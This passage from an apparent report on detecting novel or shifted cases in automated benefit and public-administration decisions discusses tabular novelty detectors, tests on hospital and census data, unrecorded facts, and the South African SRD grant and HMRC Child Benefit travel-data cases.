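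For far novelty, the researchers treated patients from the other database as novel. For near novelty, they split a single database by one characteristic. In one test, they trained the detectors on patients over 70 and treated younger adults as novel. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors as percentages. The autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it, uses the rebuilding error as its novelty score. The detectors in the last two columns use a neural network trained to predict deaths.

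| Novel patients | Autoencoder | Local outlier factor | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other database, trained on eICU | 96.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 63.6 |
| Other database, trained on MIMIC-IV | 99.8 | 99.2 | 87.4 | 99.7 | 19.5 |
| First treated outside the heart unit (MIMIC-IV) | 79.4 | 73.5 | 31.8 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| Not Caucasian (eICU) | 55.1 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
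| Younger adults (MIMIC-IV) | 56.8 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| Younger adults (eICU) | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 47.1 |

Several detectors nearly always recognised patients from the other database, but on the age test none did much better than guessing. The flow was the best detector in one test and much worse than guessing in another. In the second row, confidence ranked patients from the other database as more familiar than the hospital's own. Replacing the network with a transformer, a design that learns how fields relate to each other, raised the score for confidence in that row from 19.5% to 66.1%.

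If the record includes age, a range check would separate the two age groups perfectly. The low scores matter more for groups that no single field identifies.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that heavy overlap between the groups may explain the near-novelty results, so they also tested records in which they had multiplied one randomly chosen field by 10. The best detector reached only 84% on eICU and 78% on MIMIC-IV, which they take as evidence that detectors have room to improve. However, some of the altered records may still have looked normal, because multiplying a value close to zero hardly changes it.

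### From hospitals to benefits and justice

These results transfer only partly to public administration. An intensive care record contains hundreds of numbers calculated from repeated measurements. A benefit record has fewer fields, many of them categories, and the claimant usually fills them in once. With fewer fields, an unusual value is less diluted by ordinary ones, but an unusual situation is also less likely to appear in the record at all. Azizmalayeri and colleagues urge caution about applying their findings even to other medical tables.

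The far-novelty results are probably the easier ones to reproduce. Two hospitals may differ in their protocols as well as their patients, just as two councils may use different forms. A council can reasonably expect a detector to notice claims from another council that records income weekly instead of monthly, but it has less reason to expect this for a new kind of claimant who fills in the usual form.

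Hospitals know which patients died, so researchers can check whether a model fails on a novel group. A council's files show what officials decided, and those decisions may be wrong. A court can find out whether a defendant would reoffend on release only by releasing that person.

The tests closest to public administration use census-based records, and most examine many records together. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a model in each U.S. state to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then watches for rising errors in the other states and in later years. *Explanation Shift* (2023) compares other states with California and finds that Kansas differs most in how an income model uses fields such as place of birth. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests CALD, a monitor that checks batches of 128 records, partly on census-based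 tables. Malinin and colleagues scored census records one at a time, but their novel cases came mostly from a table about songs. None of these studies tests a detector on individual welfare claims, tax returns or criminal justice records.

### Models that read the past cases each time

Unlike the models in the early hospital tests, a tabular foundation model, a newer type, learns a general method of prediction from a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The council would give it a new claim and a context made up of the 50,000 past claims and their outcomes. The model would then predict the new claim's outcome without retraining.

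Nguyen and colleagues describe how one family of these models, which includes TabPFN, approximates the following average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of past claims, x is the new record, y is its outcome, and θ is a process that could have produced the table. Each possible process gives a prediction, and processes that fit the past claims better get more weight. During pretraining, the labelled rows and the rows to predict always come from the same process, so the model is never trained on cases where they come from different processes.

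These models have improved quickly. The first TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 fields. The version described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 fields, and its model family ranks first on seven prediction benchmarks.

A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar cases better. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed one outcome class at a time from four tables and tested whether the models' probabilities revealed cases of the missing class. TabPFN v2 had AUROCs of 51%, 52%, 53% and 67%. Three of these are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a simple neural network did better on two of the tables, though Cheng and colleagues see potential in the results.

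### A familiar claim from a new district

Even these scores may overstate a detector's performance if the test cases come from people or places already in the training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways of dividing a table for testing. A random split puts some of each district's claims in the training data and the rest in the test data. A grouped split keeps each district's claims together, so the model is tested on districts it has not seen. A temporal split tests the model on cases that came after those in the training data. The right choice depends on the intended use. A council that wants to check old claims for errors can use a random split, but one that will decide next year's claims needs a temporal split.

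Across 142 tables, Purucker and colleagues found that foundation models did well on small tables with random splits but fell behind carefully tuned conventional models on new groups. Prior Labs reports that its newest model matches the best conventional ones on new groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Both results concern prediction accuracy.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, apply grouped and temporal splits to novelty detection. Suppose the council uses a foundation model to direct requests to the right scheme, and a neighbouring district joins. The detector should pass a standard housing benefit request from that district, even though the district is new, because the model has a category for that scheme. It should flag a request for the new Crisis and Resilience Fund, because the model has no category for it.

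Wu and colleagues built the NEO-Tab benchmark to test this. It has 14 tables whose rows belong to groups, such as courses or people, or to time periods. They removed one class from the context of each table and treated it as novel. All the test rows, ordinary and novel, came from groups or periods missing from the context.

On six of the tables, all eight detectors had a higher AUROC when the ordinary test rows came from familiar groups instead. The increase was 5.2 points for an isolation forest and 15.8 for a Mahalanobis distance inside TabPFN. The ranking of the detectors also changed, so an agency that relied on a random split could choose the wrong detector.

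This happens because rows from new groups look novel even when their class is familiar. With the context held fixed, 13 of 14 detectors gave such rows higher novelty scores than rows from familiar groups. On a table about gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for familiar groups, 51% for new groups and 76% for the unknown class, so referring low-confidence cases to officials would have sent them the wrong ones. Nearest-neighbour distance detected the unknown class much better on that table, but it also tended to flag new groups.

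### Using old districts to imitate a new one

A foundation model reads its past cases afresh for each prediction, so the council can make a familiar district new by leaving it out of the context. Wu and colleagues use this in their method, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD). For the council, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the past requests into up to five sets, keeping each district whole. Leave out one set at a time and score its requests against the rest. Repeat this with random sets, which leave some requests from every district in the context.
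2. Use the scores from the left-out districts as a reference for how ordinary requests from a new district score. Convert each new score to its rank in this reference, and then to the matching point on a bell curve.
3. Calculate three distances for each request. The first is its average distance to the ten nearest past requests. The second is the same distance using only the directions that best separate the known schemes. The third is a Mahalanobis distance inside the foundation model.
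4. Give less weight to a distance that reacts strongly to new districts. If S is the chance that a request from a left-out district scores higher than one from a random set, the weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|.
5. Find the share a of left-out requests for which the model's confidence still exceeds 90%.
6. Combine the distance score v and the confidence score u, both adjusted in this way, into (v + a × u) / (1 + a).

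Suppose a request from the new district has an average distance of 1.8 to its ten nearest past requests. Only 3% of requests from familiar districts have a larger distance, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% would flag it. But when the council leaves out each of its own districts in turn, 20% of the left-out requests have a distance above 1.8, so by that standard the request is ordinary. In step 4, the formula gives 0.2 for a distance with an S of 90% and 0.8 for one with an S of 60%, so the first gets a quarter of the weight of the second.

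CCD had an average AUROC of 81.8% on the 14 tables, compared with 74.4% for a tuned nearest-neighbour detector and 56.6% for confidence. On its worst table it scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. When Wu and colleagues treated the second-smallest class as novel instead of the smallest, CCD's average fell to 68.9%, still the highest of the 11 detectors they compared. The tables cover subjects as different as dementia, mice and forests, so the averages are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on benefit requests.

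The method assumes that the new district resembles a random draw from the same population of districts as the old ones. Five urban districts are a poor guide to a rural one, and a council with only two or three districts has little to compare. CCD is also designed to accept any request whose class is familiar. If officials in the new district apply a discretionary rule differently, its requests can pass the detector and still get the wrong decision. The council's main model only awards or refuses benefit, so a boat dweller's claim belongs to a known class and CCD isn't designed to catch it. The council could still use left-out districts to set the threshold of an ordinary distance detector.

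### Loss of accuracy and detection of novelty

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of nine foundation models dropped on new groups in three tables from TableShift, a collection built for studying distribution shift. They did not test whether a detector would recognise members of those groups, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether it would.

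One table covers lead in children's blood, with training and test groups that differ in household poverty. Another covers voter turnout in U.S. presidential elections from 1948 to 2020, with the Southern states as the new group. The third covers home loan repayment, with a new group in which a different share of borrowers repaid. The AUROC in this study measures how well a model ranks people by outcome, such as voting or not voting. It was lower in the new group on every table, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for turnout to 6 for blood lead. Two of the nine models needed too much computing power to run on the turnout table.

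Models that did better on familiar groups usually did better on new ones too. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real rather than artificial tables did not make models more robust. That comparison is doubtful, because they class TabPFN v2 as pretrained on real tables, but Cheng and colleagues describe its pretraining data as artificial.

A detector that flagged every Southern voter would have a perfect detection rate in the turnout test, but most of its referrals would achieve little because the model worked almost as well in the South. The same detection rate would be more useful in the blood lead test. An agency needs to measure both the detection rate and how well the model works for each group.

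### Testing a detector before using it

Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend two sources of novel cases for testing a detector, and an agency can get both from its own files. The first is cases that the designers excluded from the training data. A council might have left out claims from people in temporary accommodation because officials always handle them by hand, and a detector should flag these as novel if they reach the automated system by mistake. The second is ordinary groups that the developers remove for the test. To test whether the detector flags boat dwellers, they would remove every boat dweller's claim, including those filed under "other", and rebuild both the detector and the decision model without them.

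Developers should treat offices the same way. If the council has eight offices, they can train on seven and test on the eighth, and repeat this for each office. To test on later years, they can train on claims up to the end of 2023 and test on claims from 2024, then move both dates forward a year. Purucker and colleagues build their temporal tests this way and always keep at least half the original data for training. In each round, developers should set the threshold using only the earlier claims.

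A claim's score should also not depend on the other claims that arrive that month. If a detector ranks each month's claims and flags the top 5%, it will flag 5% even when the whole caseload has changed. Wu and colleagues found that such ranking hid most of a nearest-neighbour detector's reaction to new groups.

Removing a group from the training data tests a detector only on situations that have already occurred. To test it on others, officials can plant realistic cases among the test claims. They might take 200 genuine claims from young single tenants and add three or four dependants to each, adjusting income and rent to fit. Multiplying the rent by 1,000 would be easier but test only far novelty. If the detector flags 120 of the 200, its detection rate for such claims is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. The council should also score the unedited originals to check that the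 added dependants caused the flags.

Developers can also cut a region out of the middle of the data, such as all families with rents between £600 and £800. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, used an automatic search to find the regions whose removal hurt a model's predictions most. They measured accuracy, but a council could run a detector on the records removed from those regions.

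For each group, developers can compare the share of claims flagged with the share the model would have decided wrongly. Officials should decide the test claims again without seeing the original decisions. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Test claims | Flagged | Wrong automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 5% | 4% |
| Boat dwellers | 70% | 40% |
| A new office | 30% | 5% |
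| The following year | 7% | 9% |
| Young tenants with added dependants | 9% | 30% |

The new office produces many unnecessary referrals, which a threshold based on left-out offices could reduce. The young tenants are a more serious problem, because the model often gets their claims wrong and the detector seldom flags them. They resemble the emergency patients in Ulmer and colleagues' tests. A specific rule for young tenants with several dependants would help more than lowering the threshold for everyone. The figure for boat dwellers comes from only ten claims, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%.

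Officials should also check why the detector flags a claim. Zadorozhny and colleagues use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the fields behind it, and suggest that experts check whether those fields are sensible reasons for the flag. If the detector flags boat dwellers mainly because their postcodes are missing, it may stop flagging them once someone fills in the postcodes.

Developers will be tempted to adjust the detector until it passes these tests. Wu and colleagues designed CCD on some groups and tested it on others they had set aside. The council could likewise use boat dwellers' records while building its detector and keep the records of people who live in caravans for the final test.

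## What if the unusual factor is not in the record?

Some facts never reach the detector. The woman who fled a violent partner owes rent on two homes for some weeks, but the council's form has room for only one. Suppose that over a few years 1,000 people apply with records identical to hers, and ten of them owe rent on a second home.

### Identical records get identical scores

A detector calculates a novelty score s(x) from a record x, so two claimants with the same record get the same score, and the detector flags both or neither. It must therefore flag all 1,000 people who share this record or none of them. More training cases or a better distance measure would change s but not this conclusion. A detector with a random element could flag some of the 1,000, but each would have the same chance of being flagged, so it would find the ten no better than a lottery would.

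The argument also applies to groups. If people who owe a second rent have the same mix of records as everyone else, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary claims will flag 5% of theirs. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

Other fields may still provide evidence of a missing fact. Suppose the form asks when the claimant moved in, and 80% of people with a second rent moved within the past month, compared with 5% of other claimants. Flagging everyone who moved within the past month would then have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. But if only 1% of claimants owe a second rent, only about one in seven flagged claimants would owe one, and the check would miss everyone with a second rent who moved earlier.

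The decision model's probability offers some protection, because it can lead to a review when outcomes for a record are mixed. In the earlier example, officials made an award to 10.8% of people with the woman's record, and to 90% of those who owed two rents. If a wrong refusal costs £150 and a review £30, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of £16, so the system refuses all 1,000. If a wrong refusal costs £600, the expected cost is £65, so the system refers them all. The ten would then reach an official, even though nothing has identified their second rent.

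### The same record with a new meaning

The proof also covers concept shift. When the government lowers the savings limit in April, a claimant with £12,000 keeps the same record and therefore the same novelty score. If the mix of records P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of scores, however much P(Y | X) changes. Adding the date of the claim to the record does not solve the problem. Every April date is new to the detector, so it would flag claimants with £12,000 no more readily than those with £2,000, whom the change does not affect.

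Officials at least know when a savings limit changes, and they can write a rule that refers every claim with savings between the old limit and the new one. They may not notice a change in something the record omits. If u stands for the unrecorded factor, then

P(award | x) = Σᵤ P(award | x, u) × P(u | x)

The second term can change while the first stays fixed. In the earlier example, the award rate rose this way because a larger share of people had a second rent.

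In tabular data, changes in the link between record and outcome seem to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), the study behind the WhyShift benchmark, Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that this kind was the most frequent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes these shifts to missing variables and hidden factors. In image data, the mix of images usually changes while the link between image and label stays the same, because people label the same photograph consistently.

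The 2024 study tested ways of adapting a model to a new place, using 7,650 pairs of places from three census-based tables about income, moving home and public health insurance. The insurance table shows one way the link between a person's record and the outcome can change. U.S. states set different rules for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so a person can qualify in one state while someone with an identical record in another state does not. The study notes that data from the old place may reveal little about the new one. A council would therefore need some outcomes from after the change.

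### The broken leg

People can sometimes see what a record lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is decisive, but it is too rare to have been included as a variable in the formula.

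Meehl did not mean this as general permission to overrule formulas, which usually predicted at least as well as experts in the studies he reviewed. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that people who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims involve an unrecorded fact that makes the model's decision wrong, and an official spots 16 of them. The official also mistakenly sees such a fact in 5% of the other 980 claims, or 49. If the model is right about 90% of those 49, overruling it corrects 5 decisions and spoils 44. In total, the official corrects 21 decisions and spoils 44. If the official made this mistake in only 1% of the other claims, the totals would be about 17 corrected and 9 spoiled. Corrected and spoiled decisions are equal when the rate is about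 2%.

So the dispute is mostly about how reliably people recognise exceptions like Meehl's broken leg. His example is persuasive because anyone can verify the injury, and it would obviously keep the person from going to the cinema. A second tenancy agreement is similarly easy to verify and clearly relevant, unlike an official's impression that a claimant seems evasive. A council could let officials overrule the model based on a document but ask for a second opinion when they have only an impression.

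Some evidence also favours human knowledge. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) cites research on a risk score for reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff who screened calls relied more on what they knew of a family's circumstances than on the score, and reduced the score's racial bias by overriding it.

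### Thousands of facts and poor predictions

A council might hope to avoid missing facts by recording far more of them. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much this helps, using data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes.

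One outcome was a child's average school grade at 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. The teams had 12,942 features collected between birth and age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers measured accuracy on other children with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a child's grade, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average grade in the training data. Predicting that average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model scored 0.19, so it reduced the mean squared error by 19% but the typical error, the square root of that mean, by only 10%.

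Across the six outcomes, the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique used. This is further evidence that checking for disagreement between models can miss the cases they all get wrong.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions of grades were so poor. They divide the expected squared error of a model f into two parts:

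E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first part, irreducible error, exists because "observationally identical" people, whose records match on every field, have different outcomes. It corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which only better information about each person can reduce. The second part, learning error, is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for people with identical records.

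The researchers then conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children had been in the training data. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or actual grade. The table shows three of the children.

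| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took his online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better one |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

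Charles moved to the basement years after the last measurement, so no survey at age 9 could have included it. Someone could have asked about Lola's neighbour, but nobody did. The survey did ask about Hennessey's mother, but its four possible answers were too coarse. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because different factors mattered for different children. Extra questions would also have made learning harder, because each one multiplies the possible combinations of answers. Even if all 12,942 existing features were yes-or-no answers, they would allow far more combinations than the number of people who have ever lived.

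The interviews cannot prove that these factors caused the grades, because the families already knew how the children had done, and people can usually find a reason afterwards. The task is also harder than a council's in one respect, since it involves predicting six years ahead. A housing-benefit claim depends mainly on present circumstances, and the claimant usually knows about a second rent on the day of the claim.

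### A burial payment counted as income

Two recent public programmes went wrong because a missing fact changed the meaning of a record. Both used data matching, which compares entries in different databases, rather than machine learning.

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in 2020 for working-age adults without an income. The South African Social Security Agency checked applicants against other government databases. According to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant is not keeping people out of work, evidence shows* (2026), the agency rejected 2.1 million early applications because the applicants appeared in the unemployment insurance database, then said that up to 85% of those rejections may have been wrong.

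In 2022 the government added a monthly check of bank accounts. At first, anyone who received R350 or more in a month could lose the grant, and the limit later rose to R624. The check could not establish what the money was for. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 because the check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial, according to Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026). A detector that used only the deposit amount could not have helped her, because it could not distinguish R1,000 for a burial from R1,000 in wages. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that such checks miss the context of informal livelihoods when no person reviews the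 result.

Missing information may not be the whole explanation. The government budgeted for 10.5 million people and introduced the bank check to stay within that budget, but only 5.2 million qualified under the new rules. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the bank check and the flawed database checks were unlawful. It also found that parts of the system's design served to keep eligible people out, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). If that was the purpose, adding a field for the reason behind each deposit would not have solved the problem.

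The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. It describes bank verification as one of its most accurate methods. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing in August 2026, the organisations that brought the case cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' appeals. The court reserved judgment, and the Department of Social Development has said it cannot finalise a new income support policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

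A match can also lead to a review instead of a refusal. In wider checks of social grant recipients, Sassa had reviewed more than 290,000 people by December 2025 and cancelled 34,661 grants, according to Daily Maverick's *The banks and the costs of verifying social grant recipients* (2026). That is about 12% of those it reviewed.

### Flights that nobody took

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2025 it used Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data came mainly from details passengers give before they travel, so it included people who then cancelled. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry, train or across the Irish land border appeared never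 to have returned.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each claimant's payments at the start. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 38% of the claimants were ineligible. Another 59%, or 14,156 claimants, had either proved their eligibility or passed a check of payroll records. HMRC's chief executive updated these figures to about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry (90%) were eligible.

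These figures are an inexact measure of the travel data's accuracy. After complaints, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have helped some ineligible people keep their payments. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC already held payroll records that would have prevented many of the suspensions. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched these records for signs that claimants were still working in Britain, which removed 13% of the matches before anyone received a letter. HMRC used temporary staff for the larger exercise, decided that the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, the check cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of those suspended. Payroll records do not cover the self-employed, so some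 genuine residents would still have remained under suspicion.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. But if the record shows a booked flight and doesn't show that the passenger cancelled, an official can't identify the case as unusual from the record any more than a detector can. Human review helps only if the reviewer can obtain the missing facts.

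### How to find the missing fact

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it added data on sea and rail crossings, restored the payroll check, and gave claimants a month to reply before it suspended payments. Of about 650 cases it had closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, up from 39% in the first exercise. The comparison is rough, because HMRC made several changes at once and most of the new enquiries were still open.

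The council has similar choices. The table gives invented results for the 1,000 people with the same record, ten of whom owe a second rent.

| Remedy | Claims with a second rent that reach an official (of 10) | Other claims that reach an official (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone with this record | 10 | 990 |
| Add a field for a second rent | 8 | 20 |
| Ask about unusual costs before refusing | 6 | 50 |
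| Put a free-text box on the form | 5 | 100 |
| Audit a random 3% of claims | 0.3 | 30 |

Adding a field is the most efficient remedy once officials know what to ask, but developers may reject it if they judge fields by average accuracy. For these 1,000 people, a field for a second rent would reduce the irreducible error from 0.096 to 0.090, about 7%, and the gain across all claims would be almost unnoticeable. Yet for the ten, it would raise the estimated chance of an award from 11% to 90%. Extra fields also lengthen the form and make a detector that adds up all differences less sensitive to any one of them. HMRC's letter to claimants who had travelled to other European countries ran to 14 pages, with more than 70 questions, and many people struggled to answer it.

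Asking the applicant can reveal facts that no database holds, such as the reason for a deposit. The council should ask before it stops or refuses a payment, because a family may not be able to wait for a correction. The question also needs to be easy to answer. HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews in its pilot, but few attended, and it dropped the interviews. People may not know which facts matter, so the question could give examples, such as a second rent or a one-off gift.

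A free-text box lets people mention circumstances that nobody foresaw. Under the simplest rule, an official reviews every claim with text in the box, as German tax law requires for returns with an entry in a special field. This needs no software to interpret the text, but many entries will be irrelevant. A language model could sort them but might overlook an unusual fact.

Saxena and colleagues analysed caseworkers' notes from a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest and found important factors that are hard to express as fields. Some of the risk to families came from the system itself, for example through excessive surveillance of parents and their lack of a say in decisions. But the researchers warn against using such notes to predict abuse, because the notes contain biases. A claimant's own account avoids the caseworker's point of view, but relying on such accounts favours people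 who write well.

A random audit directly helps few people, but its main use is to discover which facts are missing from the record and how often they matter. If officials investigate 300 automatic refusals and find six wrong, the error rate is about 2%, and could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. The auditors must contact the claimants, because rereading the record would repeat the original mistake. The audit can still miss rare circumstances. If ten of 1,000 people share one, a 3% random sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of them.

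The council could supplement the random sample with interviews like those of Lundberg and colleagues. It would choose some claims where an appeal overturned the automatic decision and some where the decision stood, and ask all the claimants about their circumstances. The interviewers would not know which group each claimant was in. If claimants whose decisions were overturned repeatedly mentioned a second rent and the others seldom did, the council would have good reason to add the field.

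## Can a change show in the whole caseload when no single case stands out?

Audits and interviews find missing facts one claimant at a time. A council can also examine its claims in bulk, because a difference too small to notice in one claim can be obvious in the average of thousands.

Suppose the average rent rises by 0.1 standard deviations, or £40 if the standard deviation is £400. A detector that flags rents more than 1.96 standard deviations from the old average would flag 5.1% of the new claims, compared with 5% before the rise, so it would be almost useless. But an average varies much less than a single claim. Measured in standard deviations of a single claim, the average of n claims has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 2,000 claims, the rise therefore has a z-score of

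z = 0.1 / (1/√2,000) = 0.1 × 44.7 ≈ 4.5

If nothing had changed, fewer than one batch in 100,000 would have an average this far from the old one. This calculation treats the old average as exact. Accounting for the error in estimating it from 50,000 past claims lowers z to 4.4.

### Testing fields separately and together

The spread or shape of a distribution can change while its average stays the same, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every possible rent, the computer finds the share of past claims and the share of new claims at or below that rent, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of past claimants and 52% of new ones pay £700 or less, the gap is at least eight percentage points. With 50,000 past claims and 10,000 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above 1.5 points in 5% of months. For categories such as the type of tenancy, a chi-squared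 test compares the counts instead.

With ten independent fields and a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one test will raise a false alarm in 40% of months. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, so each gets 0.5%, and the gap needed for an alarm rises to about 1.9 points. The £40 rise in average rent would still trigger an alarm, because it produces a gap of about four points if rents follow a bell curve.

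Separate tests miss changes in how fields combine. If people with low incomes moved into expensive flats and people with higher incomes moved into cheap ones, the distributions of income and rent could both stay the same. A joint test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records:

MMD² = S(new, new) + S(old, old) − 2 × S(new, old)

S is the average similarity between pairs of claims from the two groups named. Similarity is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The computer shuffles the claims into two random groups and repeats the calculation many times to find out how large a result chance could produce.

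Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on image sets they had altered in various ways. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as joint ones. The best method ran an existing classifier on each image and then tested the resulting probabilities one category at a time. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 images.

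The council could do the same with almost no extra work by comparing this month's estimated chances of an award with those for earlier claims. However, this comparison would miss any change in the records that did not alter the distribution of these estimates.

### A classifier for old and new claims

Developers can also turn the comparison into a prediction task. They label 2,000 past claims "old" and 2,000 recent ones "new", train a classifier on half of each group and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. If it is right on 53% of the 2,000 test claims, the z-score is 0.03 / √(0.25/2,000), or 2.7, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large less than 1% of the time.

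The classifier can detect a change in any combination of fields, but it is less sensitive to simple changes. If only the average rent has risen, by 0.1 standard deviations, even the best possible classifier will be right just 52% of the time. The resulting z of 1.8 is too low for an alarm at the 5% level. Rabanser and colleagues found that such classifiers did badly with 100 images or fewer and caught up as the number grew.

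Developers must also remove every field that reveals when a claim arrived, such as its date or serial number. Otherwise the classifier will use those fields to separate old claims from new ones perfectly, whether or not the claimants have changed. Extra fields from a new data feed would have the same effect.

A classifier has the advantage of scoring individual claims, so officials can read the 50 it most confidently labels as new. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new claims, a well-calibrated score of 75% means that this type of record is three times as common as before. The score doesn't prove that any particular claim is novel. Rabanser and colleagues also tried to find individual cases with the other tests, by checking which cases affected the result most, but had little success.

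### Novelty among ordinary-looking records

The council can't calculate the ideal novelty score, q(x)/p(x), because it has no labelled examples of the novel claims that q describes. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show that a batch of unlabelled new claims can take their place. If a share π of the batch is novel and the rest is ordinary, the batch has the distribution r(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x). Dividing by p(x) gives

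r(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x)

Whenever π is above zero, the left side increases with q(x)/p(x), so both ratios rank records in the same order. A classifier trained to distinguish past claims from the new batch estimates the left side, so with enough data it learns the best ranking without labelled novel claims or an estimate of π.

This can reveal novelty in the most familiar part of the data. Suppose a factory closes, and 500 of the month's 10,000 claims come from its former workers. Of those 500, 40% are of a type that makes up 1% of ordinary claims, such as a couple in their fifties with modest savings and no wages. The council would normally expect 100 such claims but receives 295, of which 200 come from the factory's former workers. A distance detector would pass all 295 because each resembles many past claims. The classifier would give them a high score because they are almost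 three times as common as usual, but it could not distinguish the 200 from the other 95.

A case can also be unusual when the caseload as a whole has not changed. Boat dwellers are rare, but if the usual two apply this month, the ratio for their records is about 1, so the classifier does not flag them. A council that wants to refer poorly represented cases therefore still needs a distance detector.

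Blanchard and colleagues tested the idea on 18 datasets, including "adult", which is based on U.S. census records. In that dataset, they treated one income group as novel and measured how well each detector identified it in a separate set of records. The hybrid detector in the table below adds artificial records, with values spread evenly over the possible range, to the unlabelled batch.

| Novel share of the unlabelled batch | AUROC, density of past records only | AUROC, old-versus-new classifier | AUROC, hybrid |
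|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 82.9% |
| 10% | 60.5% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| 0% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 55.6% |

The classifier helps most when novel cases are common. If the batch contains none, the classifier is trained to separate two identical groups and learns nothing. Across the 18 datasets, hybrids had the best average rank when 10% or 20% of cases were novel.

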